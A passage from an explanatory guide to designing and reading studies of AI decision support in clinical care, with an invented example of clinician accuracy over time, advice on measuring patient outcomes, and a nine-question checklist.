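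In an invented example, clinicians who have never used the AI are right 60% of the time. On their first day with it they reach 70%, but after six months they are at 66%, perhaps because they check less carefully. Colleagues who lose access after six months score 57%, three points lower than if they had never had the AI. A one-day experiment would find the immediate ten-point gain but miss both the smaller lasting gain of six points and the three-point loss when the AI is taken away. The staggered design can separate these effects, though its estimates are less precise for the same number of clinicians.

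#### Measure patients' outcomes as well as decisions

Clinicians' decisions are easier to measure than patients' outcomes, and they usually change more. But decisions that look better may not help patients, as the Utrecht trial of risk scores showed. A trial of a diagnostic display could also record how soon the right treatment started, how many patients had unnecessary tests and how many returned with a missed illness. Kappen and colleagues also advise collecting data that could explain a disappointing result, such as interviews with the clinicians.

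### A checklist for reading a published comparison

1. What decision did clinicians make, and who set the correct answers before the study began?
2. What exactly did each screen show, and did more than one element change between arms?
3. Did every case appear equally often in every arm?
4. How often was the AI wrong, and would the real system make similar mistakes on similar patients?
5. How many clinicians had already decided when the output appeared?
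6. Does the paper give accuracy in every arm separately for cases the AI got right and wrong?
7. Does the analysis allow for repeated decisions by the same clinician and about the same case?
8. If the paper calls the formats equivalent, did the researchers set a margin in advance, and does the whole confidence interval fit inside it?
9. Did the researchers follow clinicians for long enough to see habits change, and did they measure what happened to patients?
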